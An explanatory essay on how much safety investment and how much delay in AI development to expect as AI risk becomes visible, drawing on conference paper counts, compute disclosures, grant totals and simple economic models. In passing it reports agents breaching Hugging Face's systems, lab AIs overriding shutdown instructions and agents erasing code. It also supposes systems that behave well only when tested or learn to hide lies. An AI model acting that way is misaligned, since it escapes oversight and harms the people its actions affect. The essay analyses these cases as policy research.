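# How much safety investment and how much delay to expect as AI risk becomes visible

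## What is being forecast, and why does it matter?

AI safety is work to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm, including harm their developers didn't intend. As the systems grow more capable, their dangers become easier to see, and companies and governments can respond by putting more effort into safety or by slowing down. Two quantities measure this response. The safety share is the fraction of AI effort, counted in money, computing power, staff or research papers, that goes to making AI safe. The delay is how much later a stated level of AI capability arrives, or comes into use, than it would have without the response.

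Safety share and delay are both comparisons, which makes them easy to misread. A company that doubles its safety budget while tripling everything else has lowered its safety share. A delay compares the date something happens with the date it would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario from the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, assumes both dates. In it, superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task) arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have if the US and Chinese governments had not stepped in. But the group calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", so the ten years are a proposal for what governments should do rather than a forecast of what they will do. The literature often mixes the two.

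### Why developers might lose control

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Developers train a modern system by rewarding behavior that looks right to them, rather than programming its goals directly, so the system may learn a goal that earned reward in training but differs from what they intended. This may do little damage in a chatbot, but it can do much more in an AI agent, which takes many actions in a row without a person approving each one.

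In September 2026, the UN Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the General Assembly, defined loss of control as a situation in which an AI system acts on its own and people have no dependable way to steer it, limit it or shut it down. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio named three conditions for it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. Bengio said all three had come together that summer, when agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. In an earlier report, covered by the news outlet Rudaw, the panel wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees"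 that agents will not violate instructions.

Safety work can act on the goal and the environment, while a delay postpones the capability and gives safety work more time. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here for himself, argues that safety progress takes time, and that developers who lack the time to make the next generation of systems safe will fail. AI systems may come to do most of the alignment research, which Carlsmith thinks would help a lot, but it would still matter how long they had.

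An estimate of the risk from AI means little unless you know what response it assumes. Carlsmith gives an invented example with two rival countries. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country rushes to superintelligence first, 60% if the rival gets there first, and 10% if neither rushes. The technology and the difficulty of aligning it are the same in all three cases. Two people who estimate the risk at 50% and 10% might therefore disagree only about what governments will do.

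Alarming estimates and events can also change how society responds. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), Matthew Barnett complained that many stories of AI catastrophe rest on "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", in which the danger grows while society barely reacts. A risk estimate built on that assumption is too high if people do react, and one that counts on their reaction is too low if they make only gestures.

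### Four places a delay can fall

A developer trains a model, tests it and often uses it internally, and then releases it, after which other people gradually adopt it. A delay can occur at any of these stages, and the stage determines which dangers the delay postpones.

Delaying the start of training has the widest effect, because the dangerous system does not yet exist for anyone to misuse or lose control of. One way to do this is a compute cap, which limits the share or amount of compute that a company may use for capabilities research. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI systems, and capabilities research is work intended to make those systems able to do more.

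A company can also delay using a model internally after training it. The main worry at this stage is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. A waiting period addresses this directly by barring the company, for a set time after training, from using the new model to improve later ones.

Public release is the stage that outsiders notice, and its importance is easy to overrate. Holding back a release keeps a model away from criminals and careless customers, but it would not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI was still evaluating the agents when they broke in.

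Wide adoption comes last and can lag well behind the rest. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it actually does half of them. Alexander gives a 25% chance that the gap is shorter than three years, and notes that regulatory barriers could lengthen it. Such barriers might keep AI out of hospitals and law firms for years without delaying any training runs.

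The reverse can happen too. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence comes ten years late, yet only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s, according to the introduction to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. Adoption is extremely fast, but the US and Chinese governments hold back the most capable systems. For much of the period they do this by pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. In Alexander's account, *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries raise a shared ceiling on capabilities at the same rate, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human minds. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the reasoning: people cannot stave off superintelligence, but they can slow it down so that the world is ready. So "AI was delayed by ten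 years" could describe a world where offices use hardly any AI or one where AI has replaced most office workers.

### One company's pause and the world's date

Suppose company A would reach some dangerous capability in January and company B would reach it in April. A's lead, the time between it and the next developer, is three months. If A pauses for six months, its own delay is six months, but the world's delay is only three because B still reaches the capability in April. A five-year pause by A would also delay the world by three months, unless it changed what B did.

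Carlsmith calls the first part of such a pause "burning a lead", in which a company that is ahead uses its advantage to work on safety without falling behind. A company that pauses for longer is "dropping out of the race". The remaining racers are then as dangerous as before, though the company can keep publishing safety research for them to use. Delaying AI development worldwide by more than the lead requires several developers to slow down together. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that a national government could make its own companies do this, but much less hopeful about coordination between rival countries. In Alexander's telling of *AI 2040*, the US is at first reluctant to slow down because analysts keep insisting that China would use any American slowdown to gain a dangerous advantage.

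Even if everyone joins a slowdown, unusually fast progress afterwards can cancel part of the delay. Researchers may keep having ideas while they lack permission to build, then build quickly once the slowdown ends. This faster progress is called catch-up, though some writers call it overhang. If a twelve-month halt is followed by a burst that recovers five months, the net delay is seven months.

### Visible in what way, and to whom

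A warning sign is an incident or test result that makes a danger of AI visible before a catastrophe. Test results are the mildest kind. According to Rudaw, the UN panel's earlier report noted that AI systems in controlled laboratory settings had overridden their own safety instructions to avoid being shut down. An incident such as the Hugging Face breach happens to a real company outside the laboratory. Public harm, where ordinary people lose money, health or lives, is the hardest to overlook, but if a society waits for it before responding, some people will already have been harmed.

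Delay depends as much on who understands a danger as on what happens. Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and "illegible" if it is obscure, hard to grasp or in a common blind spot. Dai expects leaders to hold a system back while they see unsolved legible problems, but to deploy it despite unsolved illegible ones. On this view, a danger that is obvious to specialists may cause no delay if leaders don't understand it.

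*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise treats risk awareness among companies, governments and the public separately. An event can make the newspapers and still be almost unknown to people who matter. The author's friend, who does policy advocacy in Germany, finds that politicians are often shocked when he explains the Hugging Face incident in detail. The essay also suggests that risks could become less visible at the worst moment. Once AI systems are capable enough to take over if they escape, the remaining warning signs would more likely be incidents that companies catch internally, and outsiders would depend on the companies to disclose them.

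### Putting share and delay together

A simple formula shows why the two quantities belong together:

safety work done before a dangerous capability arrives = safety share × total research effort per year × years available

The years available are the years there would have been anyway, plus the delay. To illustrate with invented numbers, a safety share of 4% for one year yields 0.04 of one year's total research effort. A share of 10% for two years yields 0.20, five times as much. Raising only the share would yield 0.10, and adding only the extra year would yield 0.08. Because the share is multiplied by the number of years, increasing either one makes an increase in the other more valuable.

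In the formula, the years available end when the dangerous capability exists. If the danger begins inside the laboratory, a later public release does not add to those years.

The formula is a crude measure of how safe the world becomes. It counts a year of work on a superficial fix the same as a year spent on the central problem. It also ignores diminishing returns. If progress grew only with the square root of the work, the fivefold increase in the example would bring a little more than twice the progress. Some work also has to happen in order. Five four-month experiments that each need the previous one's result take twenty months. If only a year is available, finishing them requires a delay, however large the safety share or budget.

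If Dai is right, a rise in the safety share could also shorten the delay. Dai argues that solving a legible problem removes leaders' reason to wait, which brings deployment closer and leaves less time to solve the illegible problems. Several readers of Dai's post doubted this, and one found it suspicious that doing something plainly good would be harmful.

The formula also omits the harm caused by waiting, which Carlsmith roughly estimates. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly chance of a civilization-ending catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would abolish both risks, another year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misalignment by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this is easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades. Alexander adds that agreements between rivals decay,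 and notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Both are arguing about how long people should wait rather than forecasting how long they will.

### Two simple expectations

One view is that people will respond strongly once the danger from AI is plain. Barnett argued this in November 2023, after a US executive order on AI, a British summit on AI safety and a statement by leading scientists about extinction, which all came while AI was still, in his words, "relatively harmless". He expected regulation to become stricter and broader as capabilities and public fear grew. He also agreed with Stefan Schubert that an AI disaster would not fade from the news like an oil spill, because AI is poorly understood and gains power every year, while people know what an oil spill is and do not expect each one to be worse than the last. *Warning shots* (2026), another forum essay, supports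 this view with a historical example, the "Sputnik moment", in which a single event changed institutions as well as habits.

Barnett was arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2017 that there would be no "fire alarm" for human-level AI, meaning no event after which everyone knows that everyone else knows it is time to act. Part of the scenario behind Yudkowsky's view, in which a small team builds a world-changing AI in a basement, now looks unlikely. But his claim about common knowledge does not depend on that scenario, and the reactions of 2023 do not settle whether the claim is right.

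The other expectation is that competition will keep the response small, however obvious the danger. Each developer fears that if it slows down, a less careful rival will take its place. A commenter on Dai's post gave the example of the Pentagon, which announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had its "MechaHitler" incident, even though the danger was visible by then.

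People who hold this view often describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by rushing no matter what the other does. Carlsmith thinks that may be too gloomy. In his example, a country that rushes while its rival holds back raises the risk of extinction, for its own people too, from 10% to 50%, and few prizes are worth that. The situation then looks more like a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to. The two sides would still race if each expected the other to rush, or if one did not believe in the danger. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* found a similar pessimism among safety researchers, who were enthusiastic about tackling enormous difficulties in alignment but treated the difficulties of slowing down as a reason not to try.

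The two expectations need not apply equally to both quantities. A company can hire more safety staff without falling behind its competitors, but a year-long pause would usually put it behind. Visible danger could therefore raise the safety share considerably while competition limits the delay to a few months.

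## How much of today's AI effort goes to safety?

Safety's share of AI effort depends heavily on what you count. Safety made up about 8% of the papers at two leading AI conferences in 2026, and about 6% of the research compute that Anthropic used in one week of July. Safety spending is between 0.02% and 3% of investment in AI, depending on which spending is included.

These figures differ partly because they measure different things. A paper counts once whether it took a student a few months or a company thousands of chips, while investors' money pays for much besides research. The measures also define safety differently, which can affect a figure more than several years of growth does.

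### Research papers

The best long-run data come from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences, which accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted these papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety, general capabilities, ethics and fairness, and a combined class for truthfulness, reliability and explainability. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, under AI safety.

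| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers grew 111-fold, but the conferences also grew, so their share of all conference papers rose about 25-fold. The sharpest change came in 2024, when the share nearly tripled.

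The safety class covers work on frontier models (those at or near the highest level of capability reached so far) and on misalignment. A paper on chatbots that invent facts, or on bias against a group of people, would normally fall into a different class. The border is fuzzy, though, and the safety class is quite broad. It includes 657 papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and 457 on alignment training, which trains models to behave as intended. Another 783 papers are about how people attack models or trick them into misbehaving, and how to prevent this.

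Research aimed directly at loss of control is much rarer. Only 34 papers study scheming and deception by AI systems, and nine study control, which means using a model safely even if it is misaligned. Adding work on human oversight of very capable systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, monitoring, deliberately misaligned test models and the theory of agents brings the total to 347. That is 0.6% of all accepted papers, compared with 4.2% for the whole class. Including interpretability would raise the share to 1.8%.

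Much safety research also appears outside the conferences, in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts, which is probably part of why the count for control is so small. The conference share could therefore overstate work on loss of control, because the class is broad, and understate safety researchers' total output.

Most of the growth in safety papers has come from researchers outside the dedicated safety field. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organization, program or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with available full texts did. Safety may have become a normal research topic, or researchers may have learned to describe ordinary work on language models as safety work. I suspect both have happened, but I can't tell from the counts how much each contributed.

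Company publications give less clear evidence. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. It uses a language model, Gemini Flash, to estimate from each title how likely the work was to be about safety. The safety share rose over time at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind, and fell steadily at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three.

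That result is surprising, but I don't put much weight on it. Anthropic's capabilities and product teams may have started to publish more, a possibility raised in the analysis. The levels are also hard to compare across companies, because DeepMind's index lists papers while the other two companies choose what to put on their blogs. All three have commercial reasons to keep new training methods secret and few reasons to hide safety research, so safety probably makes up a larger share of what they publish than of what they do.

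### Compute inside the companies

Compute is a better measure of effort at frontier companies, since it is one of their largest costs and is hard to hide. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that developers report how they allocate compute, how much AI research AI systems do themselves, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

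Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute from July 13 to July 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research driven by AI systems used about 12%. The 6% figure is the most useful single number on the safety share, but it is one company's own estimate for about a week. Anthropic is also unlikely to be typical, because its reputation depends so much on safety.

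Anthropic uses only part of its compute for research. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the company's compute bill at $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. If research took between half and three quarters of the total, 6% of research compute would be 3% to 4.5% of all compute.

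In dollars, that would be roughly $270 million to $400 million of safety compute in six months. This assumes that the week in July was typical and that an hour of safety compute cost as much as any other hour. Anthropic's compute spending has grown quickly since then. Josh You estimated in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If safety's share has stayed constant, Anthropic would now use $300 million to $450 million of safety compute per quarter, which may be about as much as the whole company spent on compute and infrastructure in 2023.

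### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI promised far more than 6%. It announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the problem over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune magazine reported the same month that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount, citing unnamed people familiar with the team.

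The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, not a fifth of what it would have later. By You's estimate, OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold per year. At that rate the total grows 27-fold in three years, so a fifth of the 2023 amount is less than 1% of the 2026 amount. This calculation is crude, since "secured" compute could include contracts for chips that would arrive later. But OpenAI could have kept the promise in full and still devoted a very small share of its compute to safety by 2026.

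In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead. This is separate from the 20% OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team, because monitoring checks what models are doing, whereas that team was supposed to research how to align future ones.

Monitoring's share of total compute is also smaller than its overhead. If monitoring adds 20 units of compute to every 100 units of monitored work, it makes up 20 of 120 units, or about 17%. If OpenAI monitors only half of its work, the share falls to about 9%. Either way, counting monitoring as safety would put OpenAI's safety share above Anthropic's 6% without OpenAI doing any more alignment research.

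### A disclosure that outsiders could check

The Superalignment episode shows why a company's figure is more useful if someone else can verify it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a system for verifying such figures, called verified compute allocation disclosure.

A company would log every job on its chips, including how long each ran and who started it. For research jobs it would also keep the code and datasets. It would then convert time on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100, and estimate how much hardware sat idle. AI classifiers and human reviewers would label each job as capabilities work or not.

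The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an error estimate. It would also describe a random sample of its non-capabilities projects (Dean and Larsen suggest 30), with projects that use more compute more likely to be chosen. This would make it harder to hide a large training run under a harmless name. An outside auditor would check the whole disclosure.

Dean and Larsen want companies to start by putting these reports in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. Later, the reports would move to documents with stronger penalties for misreporting, such as financial disclosures. They think signing such a document would make chief executives and boards much keener to find out whether it was true.

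The proposal comes with a sample disclosure, which is easy to mistake for data:

| Use of compute | Sample disclosure | After a shift away from capabilities research |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Another 2% in the sample serves customers and also feeds back into training. Dean and Larsen call the figures an "example compute disclosure" and present them as the kind of estimate a company would end up with. They do not attribute the figures to a company or a date, so the figures are an illustration, not a measurement of what AI companies do.

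The example's numbers are realistic, though. Other research gets 4 of the 68 percentage points that go to research, or 5.9%, almost exactly the share Anthropic disclosed for July. Customers get 19%, which fits Anthropic's "less than a third". Dean and Larsen may have built the example around Anthropic's numbers, in which case it is not independent support for those numbers.

In the last column of the table, which illustrates a proposal, capabilities research loses 45 percentage points of compute. Other research gains only 7 of those points, misuse classifiers gain another 7, and most of the rest goes to customers. So a company could slow its capabilities research dramatically, for instance under the 15% compute cap that the proposal discusses, and use most of the freed compute to sell more access to its existing models.

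In the version on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean write that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail". They consider the basic system too weak to verify a slowdown, because a company under pressure could rent chips elsewhere or mislabel capabilities work. With stronger auditing, they think the error could fall to about 6%. If that means 6% of total compute, the system could distinguish 64% from 19% for capabilities research, but not 4% from 8% for safety research. It would therefore be much better at verifying a slowdown than at measuring a company's safety share.

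### Money

Philanthropies and governments awarded about $335 million in identifiable AI safety grants from the start of 2024 to mid-2026, or about $134 million per year. The figure excludes pledges and donors' published totals to avoid double counting, so the real amount is probably higher.

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, used to provide most AI safety funding. Government funding overtook philanthropy in about 2023. The largest government source is Britain's AI Security Institute, with $159 million in total, followed by ARIA, a British agency that funds high-risk research, with $74 million. Investors have put about another $268 million into safety startups, but they expect a return, so it is debatable whether this money should be counted with the grants.

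Total investment in AI is far larger. Worldwide corporate investment reached $581.7 billion in 2025, up 130% from a year earlier, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Private investment, such as venture capital, made up $344.7 billion of this, including $170.9 billion for generative AI companies.

Dividing the grants by these totals gives a share between 0.02% and 0.08%. This leaves out AI companies' own spending on safety, though people quote figures like it to show how neglected AI safety is. Anthropic's safety compute alone came to about $710 million per year at the early 2026 rate, if research took two thirds of its compute. Adding that to the grants gives about $850 million.

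| 2025 investment used as the denominator | Grants only | Grants plus Anthropic's safety compute |
|---|---|---|
| All corporate AI investment, $581.7 billion | 0.02% | 0.15% |
| Private AI investment, $344.7 billion | 0.04% | 0.25% |
| Private generative AI investment, $170.9 billion | 0.08% | 0.5% |

Even the last column leaves out salaries and every other AI company. If all the other developers together spend five times as much on safety compute as Anthropic does, which is a deliberately generous guess, the total would be about $4.4 billion, or between 0.8% and 2.6% of investment. The investment figures are for 2025 and the compute figures are for 2026, so if investment has kept growing, all of these shares are too high.

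Even allowing for this uncertainty, a single company's safety compute over six months came to $270 million to $400 million, about as much as all identifiable grants over two and a half years. Most of the money for AI safety now probably comes from the companies that build the dangerous systems, so the amount will depend largely on their budgets. A foundation that doubled its grants would barely change the overall share of AI effort that goes to safety.

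Grants are an imprecise measure of safety work. Open Philanthropy put $43.2 million into technical safety in 2017, but $30 million of that was a single grant for OpenAI's general support, and OpenAI later became one of the leading developers of more capable AI. Field-building, which includes fellowships, funds and large government programs, accounts for $326 million of the roughly $764 million in identifiable grants since the field began. Training new researchers may be a good use of the money, but it takes some years to produce safety research.

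### Staff

Stephen McAleese estimated in September 2025 that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety, with another 500 on policy and other non-technical work. The combined figure for 2022 was about 400. Staff moved into safety teams in 2026, so the current total should be higher.

It is difficult to express this as a share because there is no agreed count of people working on AI. 600 technical safety researchers would be 6% of 10,000 researchers and engineers, or 0.6% of 100,000. I made up both totals, but either could be reasonable, depending on whether you count only people who help build frontier models or everyone who trains models for a living.

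A company's safety share can also differ depending on whether it is measured by staff or by compute. Someone who studies how an AI agent might evade its monitors may need a modest number of chips, while a team training the next frontier model may need most of a data center. A company could therefore have 15% of its researchers on safety and give them 5% of its research compute, and they could still have all the compute they need. It could also hire many safety researchers and give them too few chips, which is roughly what Leike complained about.

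### Which share is the right one?

Estimates of safety's share of AI effort differ largely because they use different denominators. The AI Index's investment total is an odd measure of effort because it includes about $214 billion of mergers and acquisitions, which change who owns a company without paying for any research. The total also covers only money flowing into AI companies, so it leaves out what the big cloud companies spend on their own data centers. Google alone reported more than $150 billion of capital spending in 2025, though some of it was for things other than AI.

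Safety's share of compute would also be lower if we counted all the world's data centers. Worldwide AI computing power equals about 20 million H100 chips, and frontier developers use less than half of it, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If safety gets 4% of compute at the frontier companies and almost nothing elsewhere, it gets less than 2% of AI compute worldwide.

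I think this denominator is too broad for most questions about risk. A data center that recommends videos does little to bring superintelligence closer, and neither does much of the compute that serves customers, although the revenue helps pay for the next model. The most important comparison is between safety research and the capabilities research it has to keep up with. Anthropic's 6% comes closer to measuring that than any share of total investment does. The 6% works out to about $16 of compute for other research for every $1 for safety.

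The definition of safety matters just as much. In the sample disclosure, adding misuse classifiers to other research raises the share from 4% to 8%. These classifiers filter customers' requests, so they can block someone who wants help making a weapon, but they would do little about a misaligned model inside the company. Monitoring the company's own agents is more relevant to that problem, because it could catch a model trying to escape. Reliability work can prevent harm, since a model that makes fewer mistakes is safer in a hospital, but it could also make a misaligned model better at achieving its goals.

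Methods that help with both safety and capabilities are the hardest to classify. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, grew partly out of safety research. It also proved very good at making chatbots useful, and became standard across the industry. The number of preprints on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. If all of this work counts as safety research, the field has grown faster than almost anyone hoped, but much of the work would have happened even if nobody worried about misalignment.

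In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer mislabeling harmless work as capabilities to letting real capabilities work pass as something else. Dean and Larsen likewise count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. This makes sense for a rule that companies will try to get around, but an estimate of safety work based on it will miss some of the most useful research.

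The same rule can also err in the other direction. Westover and Sheffield would count some narrow product development as non-capabilities work, so a company's "other research" could include a new billing feature as well as a study of deception. A company that wanted to look responsible would have reason to classify as much work as possible as safety, while an auditor enforcing a cap would classify as much as possible as capabilities. The two could honestly report quite different shares for the same company in the same week.

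## What makes safety spending rise when risk becomes visible?

Even a company that cares only about profit has reasons to pay for safety work. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice can bring lawsuits, and a company whose agent deletes a customer's files will probably lose that customer. Safety work prevents some of these losses, so a profit-seeking company funds it until another dollar would earn more in capabilities research.

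Where that point lies depends partly on the customers. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) expects governments and businesses to be more cautious buyers than consumers, who often can't tell how safe a product is and don't bear all the harm it does. A company that sells to banks therefore has more reason to spend on safety than one that sells companion chatbots. CNAS also warns that AI companies' internal use of their own models can create risks that governments struggle to manage. The commercial incentive for safety is weak here, since a model that speeds up its developer's research has no outside buyer who might complain.

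### A company's choice in numbers

Suppose a company divides its budget between capabilities spending, c, and safety spending, s, and values the result as

value = a·log(c) + b·log(s)

Here a and b measure how much the company gains from each kind of spending. The logarithm builds in diminishing returns: each doubling of spending adds the same value, so the second million dollars is worth less than the first. The company does best when another dollar adds as much value in either use, which happens when a/c = b/s. Rearranging gives

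safety share = s/(c + s) = b/(a + b)

Let a be 1, b be 0.03 and the budget be $100 million. The company spends $2.9 million, or 2.9%, on safety. Then an incident raises b to 0.10, perhaps because customers start asking about security. At the old level of spending, another dollar of safety is now worth more than three times as much as another dollar of capabilities. The company moves money from capabilities to safety until an extra dollar is worth the same in either, which happens when safety spending reaches $9.1 million, or 9.1%.

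But the incident may also raise a. An agent that breaks into another company's systems is dangerous but also evidently very good at hacking, and investors may notice the skill as much as the danger. If a rises in the same proportion as b, to 3.33, the safety share stays at 2.9%. If a rises by only half, the share goes to 6.3%. So a frightening incident can leave the safety share unchanged even if everyone at the company takes it seriously.

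The formula does not include the size of the budget, so if excitement about AI triples the company's budget, safety spending triples too and safety's share stays the same. The safety team will feel that it is winning the argument, even though capabilities research is growing just as fast.

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, described a jump in *a* without using these terms. His 2023 model of AI progress includes a "wake-up", when investors realise how much AI matters. Before it, only a few risk-tolerant investors pay for large training runs. Afterwards, spending grows as munitions spending does in wartime, or as the chip industry did in its fastest periods. Davidson guessed that the wake-up would come around 2034, which now looks far too late. A real wake-up is also more gradual than the one in the model, which happens on a single date.

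People who hope for a strong response to warning signs are hoping for a similar jump in b. The same event can raise both a and b. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 set off an investment boom, and safety's share of papers at the main machine learning conferences then roughly quadrupled in two years. In academic research, at least, b seems to have risen more than a. But companies, unlike academics, have to earn back the cost of data centers, so their budgets may have moved quite differently.

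Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, predicted a major public wake-up within one to three years. Fox thought the trigger might be an accident or misuse, job losses, or something nobody expected. Fox also warned that people could become more aware of AI's benefits first, for example if AI produced an affordable Alzheimer's vaccine before it caused a serious accident. The release of the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model had already caused a mild wake-up. The reaction was nervous and often erratic, and some commentators called it a Sputnik moment, a comparison that suggests racing harder.

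### When someone else pays

The formula implies that a charity's funding for safety work can mostly displace a company's own. Suppose a donor pays for $2 million of safety work that the company in the example would otherwise have bought, and gives it the results for free. The company now acts as if it had $102 million, and wants 2.9% of that, or $2.97 million, to go to safety. It cuts its own safety spending from $2.91 million to $0.97 million and puts the other $1.94 million into capabilities research. The donation therefore raises total safety work by about $58,000.

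That is close to the worst case, because it requires the donated work to be a perfect substitute for the company's own and managers to adjust their budgets fully in response. A charity that funds methods for verifying treaties, or research on systems that don't exist yet, displaces much less company spending, because the company was not going to pay for that work. Staff who worry about catastrophe may also do better work than staff whose job is to protect the brand.

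Some evidence from another field suggests that outside money need not displace company money. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, points to the National Institutes of Health, whose research funding increased the number of biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment. ARI wants the US government to play a similar role in AI assurance, the work of checking that AI systems behave as they should. It calls the shortage of this work a market failure. In the formula, b includes only the losses the company would suffer. If an accident would mostly hurt other people, b is too low from society's point of view, even when the company has calculated its own interests perfectly.

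### Warning signs as a thermostat

A company's b changes over time, partly because of safety work. Warning signs make companies, governments and the public more aware of the risk, which leads them to put more effort into safety. For governments, this mostly means regulation. The effort reduces the number of warning signs, so people worry less and effort falls again.

As AI systems become more capable and harder to align, keeping the number of warning signs constant takes more effort. If effort lags, problems build up until one becomes too large to ignore. On this account, OpenAI's safety effort had fallen behind its models' capabilities before the Hugging Face breach, and the breach pushed effort back up. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can measure the level of effort at which the feedback loop would have settled.

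How well the feedback loop between incidents and safety effort protects people depends on how they respond to incidents. In a toy model with invented numbers, incidents per year equal danger divided by effort, and people make one unit of effort for each yearly incident. If danger is 4, the loop settles at 2 units of effort and 2 incidents per year. If danger rises to 16, it settles at 4 units of effort and 4 incidents per year, so quadrupling the danger only doubles the effort, and incidents double too.

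Suppose instead that people will tolerate two incidents per year and keep adding effort until incidents return to that rate. When danger rises to 16, effort rises to 8. This response works like a real thermostat and protects people much better.

The response to the incidents of the past two years looks more like the weaker one. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper from the research institute RAND, lists AI agents that leaked sensitive information, erased companies' code and disrupted commercial platforms. It also cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies already using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. More incidents do not prove that each use of AI has become more dangerous, since both use and reporting have grown quickly. But there is little sign of a fixed level of risk that people refuse to exceed.

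Jackson argues that companies have a selfish reason to be more careful. If AI accidents are frequent, the company that keeps the most benefit after paying for the damage wins, so a careful company could overtake one that reached advanced AI first. This incentive would raise b without any new law. It is strongest for accidents that hurt the company using the AI, and weaker when the harm falls on others or when being first brings an advantage that later rivals can't overcome.

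### How the loop can fail

People respond to the danger they can see. A misaligned system that recognises when developers are testing it could behave well until it has an opportunity to do otherwise. If it did, incidents would become rarer, awareness would fall, and companies would cut their safety effort while the danger grew. Once AI systems are capable of taking over, a safety failure may become visible only as a takeover, when it is too late to respond.

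Fixing the failures that tests reveal can make the tests less informative. Suppose developers find that a model lies in one test in twenty, and they train it on examples of honest answers until the tests detect no more lies. The model may have become honest, or it may have learned which lies developers catch. Test results and the number of customer complaints would be the same in both cases, so a company that funds safety for commercial reasons has little incentive to pay for the difficult research that could distinguish them.

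People can also get used to incidents. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, however good the safety devices. If AI accidents become a normal part of business, each one may get less attention than the one before. If each incident in the toy model prompts only half a unit of effort and danger stays at 4, effort falls from 2 to 1.4 and incidents rise from 2 to 2.8 per year.

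Even a serious incident may prompt no action if people can't agree on its cause. RAND has run exercises in which participants play out crises involving very advanced AI, and Jackson notes that difficulty attributing an event often hindered action. A power cut might be caused by a misaligned agent, a criminal using an AI tool, a foreign government or an ordinary software fault. Each cause calls for a different remedy, and only some remedies involve spending more on alignment.

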